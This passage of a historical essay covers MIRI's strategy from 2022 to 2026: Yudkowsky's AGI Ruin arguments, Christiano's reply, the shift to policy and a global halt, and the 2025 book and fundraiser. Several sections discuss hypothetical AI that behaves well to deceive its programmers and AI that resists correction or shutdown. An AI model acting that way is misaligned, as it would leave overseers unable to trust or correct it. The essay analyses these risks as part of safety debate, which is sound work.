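That June, Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a list of 43 points. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, he says he would accept an AI that did one decisive job with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism did not come from demanding a proof of safety. He thought the problem could be solved, but that people had too little time and only one try. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thought, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

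As in 2013, Yudkowsky expected many problems to appear only once an AI was too powerful to test safely, because its mistakes could kill the people who needed to learn from them. An AI might, for example, start behaving well just to deceive its programmers. He guessed that about half of all the problems would appear after that one. If there were 20 problems, and ten appeared only once the AI could deceive people, a team with a 90 per cent chance of foreseeing and fixing each of those ten would have only about a 35 per cent chance of fixing them all.

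In 2011, Carl Shulman had defended the small team on the grounds that it could stop if nobody could show its work to be safe. Yudkowsky now argued that stopping would only delay the disaster. He expected five other projects to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. If each of the five had only a 30 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be 83 per cent. Even if every powerful developer held back, weaker ones would catch up as computers and published algorithms improved. He thought the deadline would disappear only if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere.

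A careful team that reached powerful AI first would therefore have to use it to stop the others, and this pivotal act had been Yudkowsky's own plan since about 2015. He now thought that no AI could be strong enough to do it and also weak enough to be harmless:

1. People cannot stop every other project by themselves, or they would not need the AI.
2. So the AI has to find a plan that they could not have found.
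3. They cannot work out everything such a plan would do, so checking it will not make it safe.
4. An AI that can find the plan can also find ways to kill them.
5. Their safety therefore depends on its goals, which they have to get right the first time.

He had also lost hope in both goals he had once proposed. A sovereign would need to want exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and he thought this was far too complicated to teach an AI at the first attempt. A task AGI would have to let people correct it, which he considered less hopeless but still unworkable, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist correction. He compared it to training a program on arithmetic until it understands addition, and then teaching it that 222 + 222 is 555. The program might give that answer during training, but everything else it has learned implies 444, so it probably won't keep to the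 exception when the sums change. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent design for an AI that would let people shut it down.

In the original version of the list, Yudkowsky also gave up on buying talent. He wrote that nobody could pay famous geniuses $5 million each and expect great work on alignment, because the geniuses would not know where the real difficulties were and their funders could not tell good work from bad. In 2011 Muehlhauser had hoped to do something very similar with $100 million. Yudkowsky added that he had tried very hard to find someone to replace him before his health got worse.

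### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who had attended the institute's first research workshop, replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepted about half of the case, including that AI could permanently take power from people, that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision, and that there would be only one critical try.

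But he thought researchers could learn a great deal before that try, for instance by deliberately producing small examples of deception and studying them. He also saw no need for a sudden jump from a weak AI to a strong one, because developers could keep training their systems as they gradually became more intelligent.

In a hypothetical case where the jump is divided into 20 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of going fatally wrong, the total risk is about 33 per cent. If each step has a 10 per cent chance, the total is about 88 per cent. So small steps help only if they are much safer than large ones, and if people fix what goes wrong at one step before taking the next.

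Christiano thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He argued that an aligned AI could reduce the danger in less dramatic ways, by speeding up alignment research or by demonstrating the risk convincingly. People could check much of that work, because in almost every field verifying a result is far easier than producing it. A company strong enough to control the world's computers could also dictate to the world in other matters, and governments would see it as a threat to their existence. He admitted that persuading governments by ordinary means to restrict AI would be an unusual success, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave to humanity surviving at all.

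Christiano also wrote that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure to design an AI that accepts correction was "not much evidence" that nobody could. This is harsh, but the failure of about sixteen people over a few years doesn't show that thousands would fail too. Christiano still thought the problem might well be very hard. He added that Yudkowsky had wrongly expected AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. The institute had based its whole plan on that expectation.

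In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong writer who posts as lc compared both lists with the next four years of progress and found that Christiano's matched events better. Christiano had predicted that AI systems would learn from many short tasks and then combine these skills in large projects, at first alongside people. By April 2026 companies were training and using them in much the same way. Lc also complained that Yudkowsky's claims were hard to test because they relied on vague words such as "powerful".

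Commenters objected that Yudkowsky had been writing about systems more capable than those of April 2026, and that Christiano had also made wrong forecasts. Christiano's record is a reason to trust him on how AI develops before it becomes dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the methods that work until then will keep working.

### Policy before research

In a March 2023 *Time* magazine article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs, enforced by an international agreement. On 4 January 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy during 2023 and would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on.

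Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, said the institute wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. If governments would not agree to this yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI would continue its alignment research, but with less hope of finishing it in time.

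MIRI had known for years that such an agreement would be hard to reach and to enforce, and until recently it had seen more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the others. It changed its mind because it lost confidence that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

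The staff also thought they had less time. In a poll in late 2023, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until general AI, or about 2032, which was much earlier than any of the staff's estimates in 2012.

MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but less unlikely than any other plan that it knew of. Steven Byrnes later used the same argument to defend the old plan to build Friendly AI.

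One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a note to the announcement. She thought that after the next few years MIRI would be more useful as a research organisation, and that regulators and AI companies needed solid technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. She had a point, since MIRI had two decades of research experience and very little experience of influencing governments. As a charity, it also faced legal limits on its campaigning.

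### The book and the money

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. The "anyone" in the title includes careful builders. MIRI also released a draft international agreement that it believed could deal with the danger.

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that AI had changed completely since 2008 but MIRI's conclusions had not. Yudkowsky used to imagine hand-written programs, whereas today's systems learn from human writing and may pick up human values from it. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. Yudkowsky had thought that even a program whose makers understood every part would be hard to align, and nobody understands the parts of a trained neural network.

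That answer fairly represents Yudkowsky's fears about AI's goals, but the institute's hopes had depended heavily on the type of AI. It had planned to make an AI safe by designing its reasoning so that people could inspect it, and the companies were not building AI that way.

In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI received $1,802,437 from individual supporters, and that matching donations brought the total to $3,409,437, a little over half of its $6 million target. Further large donations followed, and by June 2026 MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves. It planned to spend them on new staff and more ambitious projects, so a lack of money was again not what kept it from trying to build an AI.

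The work MIRI published in 2026 was mostly meant to win support for a halt. It started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. It also collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in a memo, which it updated that October. The memo was meant to show that China has been willing to discuss international AI governance since at least 2017. China's willingness matters because a halt that leaves out a major power only gives that power time to catch up.

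### Which premise changed

MIRI still believes that the first superintelligence will decide the outcome for everyone, and that the people now trying to build one are not careful enough. The founders concluded from these premises that a careful group must build it first. But their argument also required a careful group to have a reasonable chance of getting the AI right. If a careful group has an even chance and a careless one has almost none, it matters enormously that the careful group is first. If both have almost none, it hardly matters who is first, and the only good outcome is that nobody builds the AI.

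MIRI also became less sure that AI mainly needed new ideas. After seeing GPT-4, some of its staff thought that AI might become able to destroy the world with few or no further advances in algorithms. That makes the danger more urgent, but it could also make a halt easier to enforce, because governments can find data centres but have little hope of finding a handful of people with an insight. Lc rejected Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, pointing out that building the most advanced systems requires ever more computing power and the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people.

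As a commenter noticed, however, Yudkowsky had already allowed for one exception, a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. In 2022 he had not thought this likely enough to plan for, but a year later he was campaigning for something close to it.

MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent. Its 2024 strategy said that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people are not yet clever enough to attempt alignment, and should first make themselves more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers. The enhanced people could then work on alignment. Wei Dai proposed much the same in 2011. Yudkowsky thought in 2006 that waiting was too risky, but he now wants governments to impose a delay.

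### What MIRI says about the old plan

MIRI calls its first plan a mistake. In its 2024 account, it says the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and that Yudkowsky later decided he had been "completely wrong" about this. The account then covers alignment research from about 2003, community-building until 2012, and the mathematical and engineering programmes that followed. It does not mention the plan to assemble a team and build a Friendly AI.

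In its 2025 appeal, MIRI simplified the history further. It described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AIs without a catastrophe, and did not say who would build them. MIRI now says its goal is to help humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about smarter-than-human AI.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares seems to have said publicly whether planning to build a Friendly AI at the institute was a mistake. Yudkowsky came closest in April 2022, when he wrote that he did not regret MIRI's attempt to solve alignment, because it would have been sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort would have worked. He was defending the research, not the idea that MIRI should write the AI itself. In the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, similarly wrote that the private research programme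 had been "absolutely the right bet", even though it had produced essentially nothing.
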